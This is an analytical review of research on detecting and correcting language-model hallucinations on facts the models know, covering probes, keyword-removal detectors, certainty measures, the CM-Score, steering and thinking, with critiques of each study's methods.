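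Repeated subjects can also inflate scores. ScientistQA has several questions about the same person. Tong and colleagues trained a probe on hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using questions whose deciding facts the model knew. The probe scored 0.90 when questions about one person could appear in both the training and test data, but 0.77 when they could not.

Broader training data seems to help. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on about 25,000 responses, mostly long answers on many subjects. Their linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.86 on medical questions from a dataset it was not trained on. It scored 0.85 on mathematics problems, but a method that measures disagreement in meaning between sampled answers did equally well there.

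The length of the training answers also matters. On TriviaQA, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of probes trained on short ones when tested on short answers. When tested on long answers, probes trained on short ones stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long ones, however many short answers they were trained on. Nearly all the work on HK+ errors uses short answers, so the resulting detectors may do worse on the paragraphs that chatbots usually produce.

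### From one model to another

Simhi and colleagues argue for using data specific to each model, partly because HK+ errors overlap little between models. This suggests that a detector built for one model might be of little use for another.

Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained for one model detects errors in another model's responses almost as well as in its own model's. They had Claude 4 Sonnet use web search to mark names, dates, citations and similar items in each response as supported or unsupported. They then trained a probe for each of five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, along with small adjustments to the model's weights that make errors easier to detect. To check another model's response, they passed the finished text through the probe's own model. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on responses from the probe's own model. A probe for the 24-billion-parameter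 Mistral Small also performed about equally well whether it was trained on Mistral's responses or Llama-3.1-8B's.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. The overlap figures describe which questions each model gets wrong, and these differ enough that using Llama's list of errors to label Gemma's answers would produce many false labels. Obeso and colleagues labelled the text itself, and an invented citation is invented whichever model processes it. The citation will probably be unfamiliar to all five models, so a probe on any of them can flag it. Obeso and colleagues' training data also contain errors that a model made while answering, unlike the generic datasets that Simhi and colleagues criticise.

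A small drop in overall AUROC can also hide a total failure on HK+ errors. Suppose a tenth of a model's errors are HK+, roughly the share for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA under mild prompts. If a probe's AUROC on these errors is 0.8 for its own model but 0.5 (chance) for another, while its AUROC on all other errors stays the same, its overall AUROC falls by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. That drop is within the range that Obeso and colleagues report. They did not separate the two kinds of error, so their results cannot rule out such a failure.

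Their labels may also favour errors from ignorance. The labelling system marked an item as hallucinated if the search found too little information to decide, which is more likely for obscure names. A probe could therefore score better by flagging anything unfamiliar. The labels are also noisy. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%, and in a separate test with planted errors, the system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

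A second model may even be better at catching HK+ errors than the model that made them. If Gemma knows Greenland's national animal and does not share Llama's error, its hidden states might respond differently to "Arctic fox". Probes on larger models did better on every model's responses, which is consistent with the idea that the checking model's knowledge matters, though these probes also had more adjustable parameters. Repeating the experiment on HK+ errors alone would test whether a second model catches them better. A second model is less suited to predicting an error before the answer exists, because its hidden states do not show what the first model is about to generate.

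### Detecting errors by removing keywords

The detectors discussed so far mostly observe the model as it answers. Tong and colleagues instead built one that changes the question and measures the model's response. They based it on their account of HK+ errors, in which a keyword strongly linked to the wrong answer outweighs the rest of the question.

The method compares the model's answer with an alternative, such as the other scientist in a ScientistQA question. It divides the prompt into two-word pieces and neutralises them one at a time, measuring how much this changes the model's preference between the two answers. Then it deletes the piece with the largest effect and repeats the process on the rest. A classifier uses the measurements from both rounds and hidden states to predict whether the original answer was right.

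The second round is useful because the deletion should affect right and wrong answers differently. In one question, the phrase "received an honorary doctorate" led the model to wrongly choose Peter Higgs over Stephen Hawking. Without the phrase, the model preferred Hawking. In another question, the model correctly chose Shinya Yamanaka. Deleting the most influential phrase left it almost undecided, but it did not clearly prefer the wrong person.

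The table compares AUROC for several detectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Detector | ScientistQA, facts known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword removal | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 |
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.730 | 0.646 | 0.873 | 0.806 |
| Contradictions between sampled answers | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 |
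| Spread of meanings across sampled answers | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 |
| Comparison of both answers with reference text | 0.926 | 0.987 | 0.823 | 0.506 |

On ScientistQA questions about facts the model knew, keyword removal scored 0.910, the best result of any method without access to the scientists' profiles. It scored 0.822 for Mistral-7B and 0.861 for Qwen2.5-7B. Methods based on sampled answers did poorly, as one would expect if the model keeps giving the same wrong name.

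Removing keywords accounts for only a small part of the Llama score. A classifier that used hidden states for both candidate answers reached an AUROC of 0.894 without removing any keywords. Removing them helped more for Qwen, raising AUROC from 0.762 to 0.853. It also helped more when the researchers trained the classifier on scientists and tested it on athletes, musicians and buildings, with gains of 0.04 to 0.20 depending on the model.

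The detector also benefits from having an alternative answer, which ordinary questions do not provide. On TriviaQA, the model had to choose between the right answer and a prepared wrong one, so one of the detector's two candidates was always right. Without an alternative, AUROC on ScientistQA questions with known facts fell to 0.866 for Llama, 0.736 for Mistral and 0.758 for Qwen.

In one transfer test, Tong and colleagues trained detectors either on just the ScientistQA questions about facts the model knew or on all ScientistQA questions, many of which the model got wrong out of ignorance. They then tested both versions on 849 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings whose answers the model knew. Keyword removal scored 0.931 when trained on known facts and 0.923 when trained on all questions, while the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.677 to 0.598. Including errors from ignorance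 thus did little harm to keyword removal but seems to have hurt the probe, even though the mixed training set was more than twice as large.

Keyword removal transferred less well to a new task. A Llama detector trained on TriviaQA scored 0.709 on DROP, a reading comprehension test, compared with 0.919 for one trained on DROP.

### Four causes of error and their detectors

Tong and colleagues argue that no detector is best everywhere because errors have different causes. They distinguish four causes and suggest which detectors suit each. To sort errors from ScientistQA and TriviaQA, they first test the relevant facts separately and estimate the probability that the model prefers the right alternative. They then ask the original question six more times.

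| Cause | Probability in the separate test | Wrong answers out of six | Suggested detector | Share of errors, all ScientistQA | Share of errors, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | Below 0.25 | Any | Outside evidence | 5% | 48% |
| Knowledge deficit | 0.25 to 0.75 | Any | Sampled answers or hidden states; outside evidence if available | 43% | 37% |
| Context distraction | Above 0.75 | 5 or 6 | Keyword removal | 35% | 11% |
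| Unstable inference | Above 0.75 | 2 to 4 | Sampled answers or hidden states | 15% | 2% |

Wrong knowledge and knowledge deficit roughly correspond to HK-, while context distraction and unstable inference roughly correspond to HK+. The match is loose because choosing between two alternatives is easier than giving the right answer six times without help.

The suggestions are reasonable. If a model has learned a falsehood, its sampled answers will be consistent and the error need not depend on a misleading keyword, so only outside evidence is likely to expose it. Varying answers are a sign of possible error when the model does know the fact. Removing keywords should work best when a few words reliably cause the error, and less well when the interference is spread over several reasoning steps.

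The results support this scheme only in part. Distraction causes a larger share of errors on ScientistQA questions with known facts than on the full set, and keyword removal does better on the known facts, as predicted. But the middle-layer probe also does better on them. On TriviaQA, keyword removal scored 0.949 and the comparison with reference text scored 0.823. Under the scheme, outside evidence should do better there, because wrong knowledge and knowledge deficit together cause 85% of errors. The choice between two prepared answers may explain some of this, but a high score for keyword removal does not show that distraction caused the errors.

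Tong and colleagues compare results on whole datasets, but a direct test would report each detector's AUROC separately for each cause. They show that combining detectors can help. On GSM8K, where both distraction and unstable or missing knowledge are common, combining keyword removal with contradictions between samples reached an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.783 for the better of the two alone. The same combination brought no gain on ScientistQA. Choosing a detector by cause is not yet possible in practice, because sorting errors by cause requires knowing the right answer.

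## Errors made with confidence on known facts

Many detectors rest on the assumption that a model is less certain when it is wrong. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues tested this assumption on facts that models know. They found that 9% to 43% of HK+ errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. They call such an error a *certainty misalignment* (CM). "Certainty" here means the probabilities behind an answer, not its wording. A model that answers "Arctic fox" without hedging may have given that answer a probability of 0.95 or 0.35.

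### Three measures of certainty

The simplest measure of confidence is p₁, the probability of the answer's first token. Another is the gap p₁ − p₂, where p₂ is the probability of the second most likely token. A gap near zero means the two tokens were almost equally likely.

*Semantic entropy* takes meaning into account. Researchers sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and estimate the probability P(c) of each meaning c. Then

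SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

The entropy is 0 if every answer has the same meaning, and it grows as the answers spread over more meanings, so low entropy counts as high certainty.

Suppose a model asked for Greenland's national animal gives "Arctic" a probability of 0.45, "White" 0.35 and "Polar" 0.20. Its greedy answer, "Arctic fox", has a first-token probability of 0.45 and a gap of 0.10, so the model looks unsure. But "white fox" is another name for the same animal. Grouped by meaning, the answers have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, and

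SE = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50,

compared with 0.69 for two equally likely meanings. By this measure the model clearly favours one answer.

To measure semantic entropy, Simhi and colleagues sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and one at 0.1, and used a smaller language model to check which answers imply each other. For the other two measures, they skipped opening words such as "The answer is". The entropy formula in *HACK* averages −ln P(c) over the meanings without weighting them. As printed, it gives 0.92 in the example above, which is more uncertainty than an even split would give. The researchers probably averaged over the sampled answers instead, which gives the usual entropy.

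None of these measures tests whether an answer is true. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can make up content with low entropy, and that a trained refusal such as "I don't know" has the same low entropy as a confident right answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as a way to detect only some hallucinations, called confabulations. In that literature, confabulations are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Kim and colleagues use the word for persistent errors, which are almost the opposite.

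### Four combinations of knowledge and certainty

*HACK* crosses the HK+ and HK- labels with high certainty (HC+) and low certainty (HC-):

| | High certainty (HC+) | Low certainty (HC-) |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the answer (HK+)** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **The model does not know it (HK-)** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Some of the names are misleading. An "uninformed guess" may be a falsehood the model memorised from its training text, and "informed hedging" may contain no hedge. Associated errors, which have low entropy, can fall in either cell of the high-certainty column.

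*Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?* (2025) divides hallucinations into overconfident and unaware types by how often the model repeats its answer. It doesn't test whether the model knows the correct answer, so its overconfident class includes both certainty misalignment, where the model is confidently wrong about something it knows, and uninformed guesses. This difference matters for the argument in *HACK* because a model's certainty about a falsehood is less puzzling if it never learned the truth.

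### How Simhi and colleagues identify CM errors

In the February 2025 version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues called these errors CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". Both that paper and *HACK* require that the model pass the six-answer knowledge test but answer a natural prompt wrongly with certainty above a threshold. *HACK* uses the Realistic prompts, divided into seven groups.

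The threshold T* is the value of t that minimises

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t).

The two groups, HK+ errors and right answers to known questions, are equal in size, which makes the threshold stricter. When prompted with a childlike request for help, for example, Llama-3.1-8B made 643 HK+ errors on TriviaQA and gave 17,180 right answers. At that ratio, the right answers would dominate the sum and lower the threshold, so more of the errors would count as certain.

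The table gives the share of HK+ errors that qualified as CM in two versions of Mistral-7B.

| Measure | Base, TriviaQA | Base, Natural Questions | Instruct, TriviaQA | Instruct, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 42.1% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |

These figures are shares of the errors on known facts, and such errors are uncommon. Under the childlike prompt, base Mistral gave wrong answers on about 3.5% of the TriviaQA facts it knew and 10.7% of the Natural Questions facts it knew. If the shares for first-token probability apply to that prompt, CM errors occurred on roughly 0.6% of known facts in TriviaQA and 4% in Natural Questions.

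Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, made Mistral more certain of its errors. About 20% of the base model's HK+ errors on TriviaQA had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. After instruction tuning, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The shares in the table do not rise consistently because each model has its own threshold. Gemma-2-27B was as certain of its HK+ errors as Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more so.

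### Whether the same errors recur

CM errors recur on the same questions across prompts more often than chance would predict, which suggests that their high certainty is not random. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between the CM errors under each pair of prompt groups and compared it with the overlap between equally large random sets of HK+ errors. For base Mistral on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the Jaccard similarity was 40.6%, against 13.6% for random sets. If the sets are of equal size, about 58% of the CM errors under one prompt recurred under another, compared with 24% for random sets. With semantic entropy, the similarities were 18.2% and 6.4%.

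That rules out pure chance, but a random set is an easy comparison to beat. How certain a model is about a question probably changes little between similar prompts, so selecting errors by almost any level of certainty should produce some overlap. Simhi and colleagues also ran a better control, which compared the CM errors with an equal number of the least certain errors. These are the Jaccard similarities between the childlike prompt and Alice-Bob, again using first-token probability:

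| Model and dataset | Random errors | Least certain errors | CM errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 12.5% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 3.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% |
| Mistral-Instruct, TriviaQA | 8.0% | 14.4% | 36.5% |
| Gemma-Instruct, TriviaQA | 8.1% | 19.4% | 35.7% |

In the two base models, the least certain errors also show most of the excess over chance. The evidence that CM errors are unusually persistent is therefore much stronger for the instruction-tuned models, where CM errors recur at least roughly twice as often as the least certain errors.

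### Objections to the threshold and the labels

A threshold that minimises misclassification is not necessarily high. For base Mistral under the childlike prompt, it was 0.5. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* includes an answer by Gemma among its examples of high certainty, although the answer's first token had a probability of only 0.31. At temperature 1, Gemma would usually have begun with a different token.

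When right and wrong answers overlap in certainty, some CM errors are almost guaranteed, because even the best threshold will usually leave some wrong answers above it. The 9% to 43% is in effect the miss rate of a detector that uses the same measure and threshold, so a poor measure of certainty would produce many CM errors by itself. Simhi and colleagues respond that high-certainty errors remain across a range of thresholds. The instruction-tuned Mistral's errors at a certainty of 0.9 and above are hard to attribute to a lenient threshold.

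Simhi and colleagues found that CM errors had shorter first tokens than low-certainty errors across models, datasets and measures, but could not explain why. As with commitment failures, the first token's probability may come partly from other answers, since a short token, such as a single letter, can begin many of them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because semantic entropy, which compares whole answers, also identifies CM errors.

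Labeling mistakes may matter more. A right answer that the grader marks wrong looks just like a CM error, because the model knows the fact and is usually certain of a right answer. At least two of the six examples in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* are doubtful. In one, the instruction-tuned Gemma was asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space* and changed its answer from June Lockhart (the 1960s series) to Molly Parker (the remake). In the example with the 0.31 probability, the model was asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, and its "wrong" answer, "species richness", is arguably better than the gold answer, "biodiversity".

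A few right answers mislabelled as errors could make up much of the CM class. If 5% of the supposed HK+ errors were right answers, and 80% of right answers exceeded the threshold, the mislabelled answers would add 4 percentage points to the CM share. That is more than a third of the 11.2% that semantic entropy gives for base Mistral on TriviaQA. The researchers' filter for synonyms and near-matches cannot detect a second right answer to an ambiguous question.

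Other examples are clear errors. The instruction-tuned Llama first answered that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride, then changed its answer to hydrogen gas with a probability of 0.98. The instruction-tuned Mistral gave J.K. Rowling as the publisher of one of her own novels with a probability of 0.99, although it had correctly answered Scholastic in the knowledge test.

### The CM-Score

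To find out whether existing remedies work on these errors, Simhi and colleagues introduced the *CM-Score*:

CM-Score = |M ∩ C| / |C|,

where C is the set of CM errors and M is the set of errors that a method prevents, by abstaining or by correcting the answer. A score of 1 means that the method prevented every CM error. The strict version counts only errors that all three measures rate as certain, and a flexible version, CM-F, counts errors that at least one measure does.

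Suppose a model makes 100 HK+ errors, 20 of which are CM. A method that prevents 4 of the CM errors and 72 of the other 80 prevents 76% of all the errors, but its CM-Score is only 0.2.

Simhi and colleagues compared several methods for reducing hallucinations on six models of seven to nine billion parameters. Two certainty-based methods abstain when sampled answers vary too much or have low probabilities. Two others rely on prompts, one of which asks the model to reflect on its answer. Another uses a linear probe and abstains when the hidden state at layer 15 indicates an error. The probe had the highest CM-Scores, followed by the certainty-based methods and then prompting. The certainty-based methods did well on accuracy and on hallucinations in general, but much worse on CM errors. The probe's performance differed little between these measures.

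Much of the failure of the certainty-based methods follows from the definition of CM errors. These are errors that count as certain on measures of certainty, so a method that abstains only when certainty is low should miss them. The results for the prompting methods are more informative because these methods do not select answers by measured certainty, yet they had the largest drop on CM errors. However, they were tested only on the three instruction-tuned models, so their averages are not strictly comparable with those of the other methods.

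The researchers then trained a probe with extra CM cases, which made up 65% of its training data. The probe beat existing methods on the CM-Score by 1% to 5%. The published version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* also adds a probe-based remedy to the February text. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues call their gains slight and describe preventing CM errors as an open problem.

The CM-Score does not penalize rejecting right answers, so a method that always abstains would score a perfect 1. Training on more CM cases might raise a probe's score by making it abstain more often in general, without making it better at recognizing these errors. Simhi and colleagues report accuracy on right answers separately, and a fair comparison needs both figures.

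### Confident errors under other definitions

AUROC does take right answers into account. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used it to compare detectors on *self-consistent errors*, where 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. They call all other errors inconsistent. To make the comparison fair, they used equal numbers of errors of each kind, with equal numbers of right answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the detectors scored as follows:

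| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| The model's own rating of its answer as true | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy again scores near chance largely because of how the researchers chose the errors. That choice does not explain the probe's drop from 0.93 to 0.79, which fits the weaker signal that Orgad and colleagues found for repeated errors. A second model helps because it often does not make the same error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

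Tan and colleagues did not test whether the models knew the right answers, so their self-consistent errors include confident ignorance as well as CM errors. Confident ignorance may be just as hard to detect. When Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors on two models, the detectors missed on average 36% of semantic illusions, which are errors that some rewording corrects, and 34% of confabulations, which no rewording corrects. The researchers then added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", and reclassified any confabulation for which it ever did so. Confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the errors, and the detectors missed half of those that remained. Detectors differed widely, but their average results don't suggest that confident errors are hard to detect only when the model knows the answer.

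### Larger and newer models

The largest model in *HACK* is Gemma-2-27B, from 2024. Tan and colleagues provide evidence about certainty in larger models. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families (1 to 72 billion parameters), inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so a growing share of the remaining errors was confident.

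Yeom and colleagues found a similar pattern for commitment failures. They conclude that instruction tuning makes models commit more sharply to an answer, especially larger models, and that this produces both helpful answers and confident errors. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* suggests that misleading correlations, such as the link between a surname and a nationality, are one source of such errors. In its experiments, these correlations led to confident errors that detectors missed and that persisted in larger models and after models were trained to refuse.

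There is less evidence on the newest models. The ScientistQA results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from 2026, do not show how certain the models were. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured the confidence of models judging whether a text contained a hallucination. Two GPT-6 models were clearly more overconfident than the other judges, meaning that their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by more. Judging a text is a different task from recalling a fact, so this is only indirect evidence that the GPT-6 models make CM errors. A direct test would repeat the procedure in *HACK* on them. Semantic entropy would be the best measure of certainty for this test because it can be estimated from sampled answers even if a company does not release token probabilities.

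## Remedies that draw out knowledge the model has

If a model has stored the right answer but gives a wrong one, a remedy can try to draw that answer out without supplying any facts. In 2024, Simhi and colleagues tested adding an instruction to be factual, and in *HACK* they tested steering. Calderon and colleagues used WikiProfile to measure the effect of letting the model think first.

| Remedy | Corrected where the model had shown knowledge | Corrected where it had not |
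|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be factual | 9–51% of HK+ errors | 0.8–3.2% of HK- errors |
| Steering (TriviaQA) | 13–21% of HK+ errors | 5–7% of HK- errors |
| Thinking (WikiProfile) | 40–65% of encoded facts not known without thinking | 5–20% of facts not encoded |

The figures for thinking are based on a different test of knowledge from the six-answer test, which would label as HK- many cases where the model fails to recall a fact it has encoded. Thinking therefore probably corrects some errors that Simhi and colleagues count as ignorance.

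### An instruction to be factual

Simhi and colleagues added one sentence at the start of the prompt, asking for answers that are "entirely factual and precise, regardless of any issues in the text". They kept the rest of the prompt, including the original opening that had led to the error, and tested this on 500 errors of each kind.

The two highest correction rates, 49% and 51%, come from Mistral under the Snowballing prompts, which contain false examples. When the researchers reworded the instruction slightly, these rates fell to 18% and 16%. Under the milder prompts, the first wording corrected 17% to 35% of HK+ errors and the second 15% to 26%. The gap between HK+ and HK- errors remained after the rewording, which supports Simhi and colleagues' statement that the exact phrasing is not crucial, but the size of the effect did depend on the phrasing.

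The instruction helps even under the Truthful prompts, which is odd because they already include a request for factual answers. Simhi and colleagues made these prompts by paraphrasing "Generate answers that are entirely factual and precise", and the remedy uses almost the same words. Yet adding it corrected 17% to 27% of the errors that the models had made under Truthful prompts on TriviaQA. Part of the benefit may come from changing the prompt at all, regardless of the new sentence's content.

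Other results support this suspicion. Replacing one mild opening with another makes about 36% to 55% of a model's HK+ errors disappear, at least as many as the instruction corrected under mild prompts. But the swap isn't a remedy, because it causes about as many new errors on other questions. The instruction may do the same, and the published correction rates wouldn't show it because they cover only questions the model had got wrong.

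Even if the instruction made only a small share of right answers wrong, that could cancel its benefit. Under Truthful prompts, Llama-3.1-8B got 5.3% of its known TriviaQA facts wrong, and the instruction corrected 19.4% of those errors, a gain of about 10 answers per 1,000 known facts. Losing 1.1% of the right answers would erase that gain. A fair test would count these losses and compare the instruction with a neutral sentence of the same length.

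The instruction adds only a few tokens to the prompt and needs no access to the model's hidden states. But other prompting methods did worst on the confident HK+ errors that *HACK* singles out.

### Steering

Simhi and colleagues steered *attention heads*, the units in each layer that carry out attention in parallel. They recorded the heads' vectors at the last token of each answer, then averaged them separately for right answers (F) and errors (H). While the model ran, they changed a head's vector E to

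E′ = E + α(F − H),

where α sets the strength. This moves the vector away from the typical error and towards the typical right answer. The shift is the same for every question, so it cannot contain the answer to any particular one.

Simhi and colleagues steered only the 48 heads whose vectors best allowed a linear classifier to distinguish errors from right answers. To choose this setting, they compared steering different parts of Llama-3.1-8B on a small set of Natural Questions items. Steering the MLP modules at α = 5 corrected 32% of HK+ errors but spoiled 15% of right answers. Steering the heads at α = 10 corrected 29% and spoiled 10%, and at α = 5 it corrected 13% and spoiled 2%. Steering the full hidden states in five layers left no right answers. They chose the heads and α = 5 because this did the least damage.

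Even this mild steering would usually do more harm than good if a developer applied it to every question. The table shows the results on TriviaQA under Realistic prompts. The last two columns are calculated from each model's error rate.

| Model | HK+ errors corrected | HK- errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Gained per 1,000 known facts | Lost per 1,000 known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
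| Gemma-2-9B | 21.2% | 4.7% | 1.1% | 8 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.8% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 8 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 18.5% | 6.3% | 2.6% | 9 | 25 |

Of 1,000 facts that Llama knows, it gets about 52 wrong under these prompts. Steering corrects 8 of them but turns 29 of the other 948 answers from right to wrong. The percentage of right answers lost is small, and Simhi and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, but right answers outnumber HK+ errors by so much that losses exceed gains in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The exception is Mistral on Natural Questions under Truthful prompts, where steering gains about 22 right answers and loses 13.

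A developer could instead steer only when a detector flags a likely error. Suppose the detector catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 20% of the right answers, and steering works equally well on flagged and unflagged answers. Llama would then gain about 6 correct answers and lose about 6. Steering adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internals and a labelled set of its errors.

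### Steering as a check on the HK+ and HK- labels

Simhi and colleagues argue that these results validate their labels because steering adds no facts and so can succeed only where the model already knows the answer.

The HK- errors that steering corrects are a problem for this argument. If steering can only release stored knowledge, every one of them must have the wrong label. In the 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues explain the few HK- errors that their instruction corrected in this way, as a small set of mislabelled cases. But steering fails on most errors even when the model does hold the answer, so the corrected cases would be only a fraction of the mislabelled ones. Suppose steering corrects 15.8% of Llama's errors where the model has the knowledge and none where it lacks it. Correcting 4.9% of HK- errors would then mean that the model holds the answer to about

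4.85 / 15.76 ≈ 31%

of the questions labelled HK-. The same calculation gives 22% to 56% for the other models and prompts on TriviaQA. Taken at its word, the assumption behind the validation casts serious doubt on the HK- label.

Alternatively, steering may sometimes produce a right answer by luck. When asked how many pipers there are in *The Twelve Days of Christmas*, Llama answered 12 instead of the gold answer, eleven, and the question received the HK- label. Steering the model away from "12" could easily produce "eleven" even if the model had not learned the line. But if luck explains corrected HK- errors, it can also explain some corrected HK+ errors, so a correction would not prove that the model knew the answer.

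Both probably happen. Either way, whether steering corrects a particular error is weak evidence of whether that error is HK+ or HK-. On 10,000 TriviaQA questions under Realistic prompts, Llama would make about 340 HK+ errors and 3,060 HK- errors. Steering would correct roughly 54 of the HK+ errors and 149 of the HK- errors, so nearly three quarters of the corrected errors would be HK-. A failed correction is also weak evidence that an error is HK-, because steering leaves at least 79% of HK+ errors on TriviaQA uncorrected.

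The difference between the two groups is real, but it has other possible explanations. Simhi and colleagues made one vector from HK+ errors and another from HK- errors, and used each only on its own kind, so the difference could come partly from the vectors. HK+ errors are also unstable by construction, so even a random vector might return some of them to the right answer. Applying random vectors of the same length, and applying the HK+ vector to HK- errors, would test these explanations, but the experiment included neither control. The difference is also not always large. For Gemma on Natural Questions under the Alice-Bob prompt, steering corrected 7.3% of HK+ errors and 4.9% of HK- errors.

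Steering therefore shows that the two groups differ on average, but not that the model has the knowledge in one and lacks it in the other. Simhi and colleagues take the HK- results as a sign that the field needs better ways to detect knowledge.

### Thinking

On WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues compared two groups of facts that a model does not know without thinking, those it encodes and those it does not. The table shows the share of each group that became known with thinking, calculated from the sizes of the paper's five profiles.

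| Model | Encoded facts recovered | Facts not encoded but answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 17% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 13% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 42% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11% | 1% |

Calderon and colleagues give the range for facts not encoded as 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. The profile sizes fit the wider range better. Some of these percentages are based on very few facts. Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts, so its 16% represents about six.

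The Gemini and GPT-5 models were trained to think, whereas GPT-4.1 and Gemma reason step by step only when prompted. In the models trained to think, thinking made right answers more consistent across the eight responses to a question. Prompting the larger Gemma models to reason made them more likely to give at least one right response but less likely to be consistently right. Calderon and colleagues conclude that prompting Gemma to reason mainly makes its answers more varied, and that better recall may depend on training. They caution that the models also differ in size and data.

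Some recovery would occur even without thinking, because a model that narrowly fails the knowledge test may pass on a second run. Suppose it has an 80% chance of a right response to each of the four questions about a fact. It then passes the test 79% of the time, so after a failure it would usually pass on a second run. Encoded facts are probably closer to the threshold than unencoded ones, so they would also be recovered more often by chance. But chance cannot explain why the trained models became more consistent overall.

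Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 percentage points for rare facts and by 11 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

The ScientistQA results offer a comparison closer to HK+ errors. With high instead of low thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 84% fewer errors on questions whose deciding facts it knew, and 58% fewer on the rest. However, the questions counted as known differ somewhat between the two settings, because Claude also knew more of the separate facts with high thinking.

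### Why thinking helps with a single fact

Thinking clearly helps with mathematics problems, where each step builds on the last, but it is less clear why it should help a model name a bassist. The model might infer an answer from other facts, such as that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a club there where new bands played. Calderon and colleagues consider better recall a more likely explanation, because their questions don't require this kind of inference.

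In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied models whose thinking could be switched on or off. They used SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset of simple questions generated from templates. On SimpleQA-Verified, they found no sign that thinking helped more with complex questions than with simple ones, although only about a tenth of those questions had more than one step.

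Gekhman and colleagues' first explanation is that thinking gives the model extra computation. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation it can do before its first answer token. Each thinking token gives it another pass through those layers, and later tokens can use the results of earlier passes. To isolate this effect, they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original's length.

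Repeating the filler sentence raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy helped less, so switching on the thinking mode does not explain the whole benefit. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved as filler increased to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

In one case, the model said Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019. With thinking, it gave the right year, 2018, though its thinking only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. Long filler also led to 2018, but a single copy did not. A model can easily correct a one-year error by luck, so the averages are better evidence than this example.

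The second explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any statement that gave the answer, and supplied the list to the model with thinking either on or off. In both cases, the list helped more than filler of similar length. On EntityQuestions, giving the model the list with thinking on worked as well as full thinking and took far less computation.

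When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. When the researchers removed the entry for the tenth king and supplied the other facts with thinking off, the model still answered correctly. When they supplied filler instead, it named the seventh king. The list works rather like the passages in WikiProfile, except that the model produced the hint itself. The hint may sometimes be too strong, because the filter removed only statements that tied the answer to the question and could leave the answer's name elsewhere in the list.

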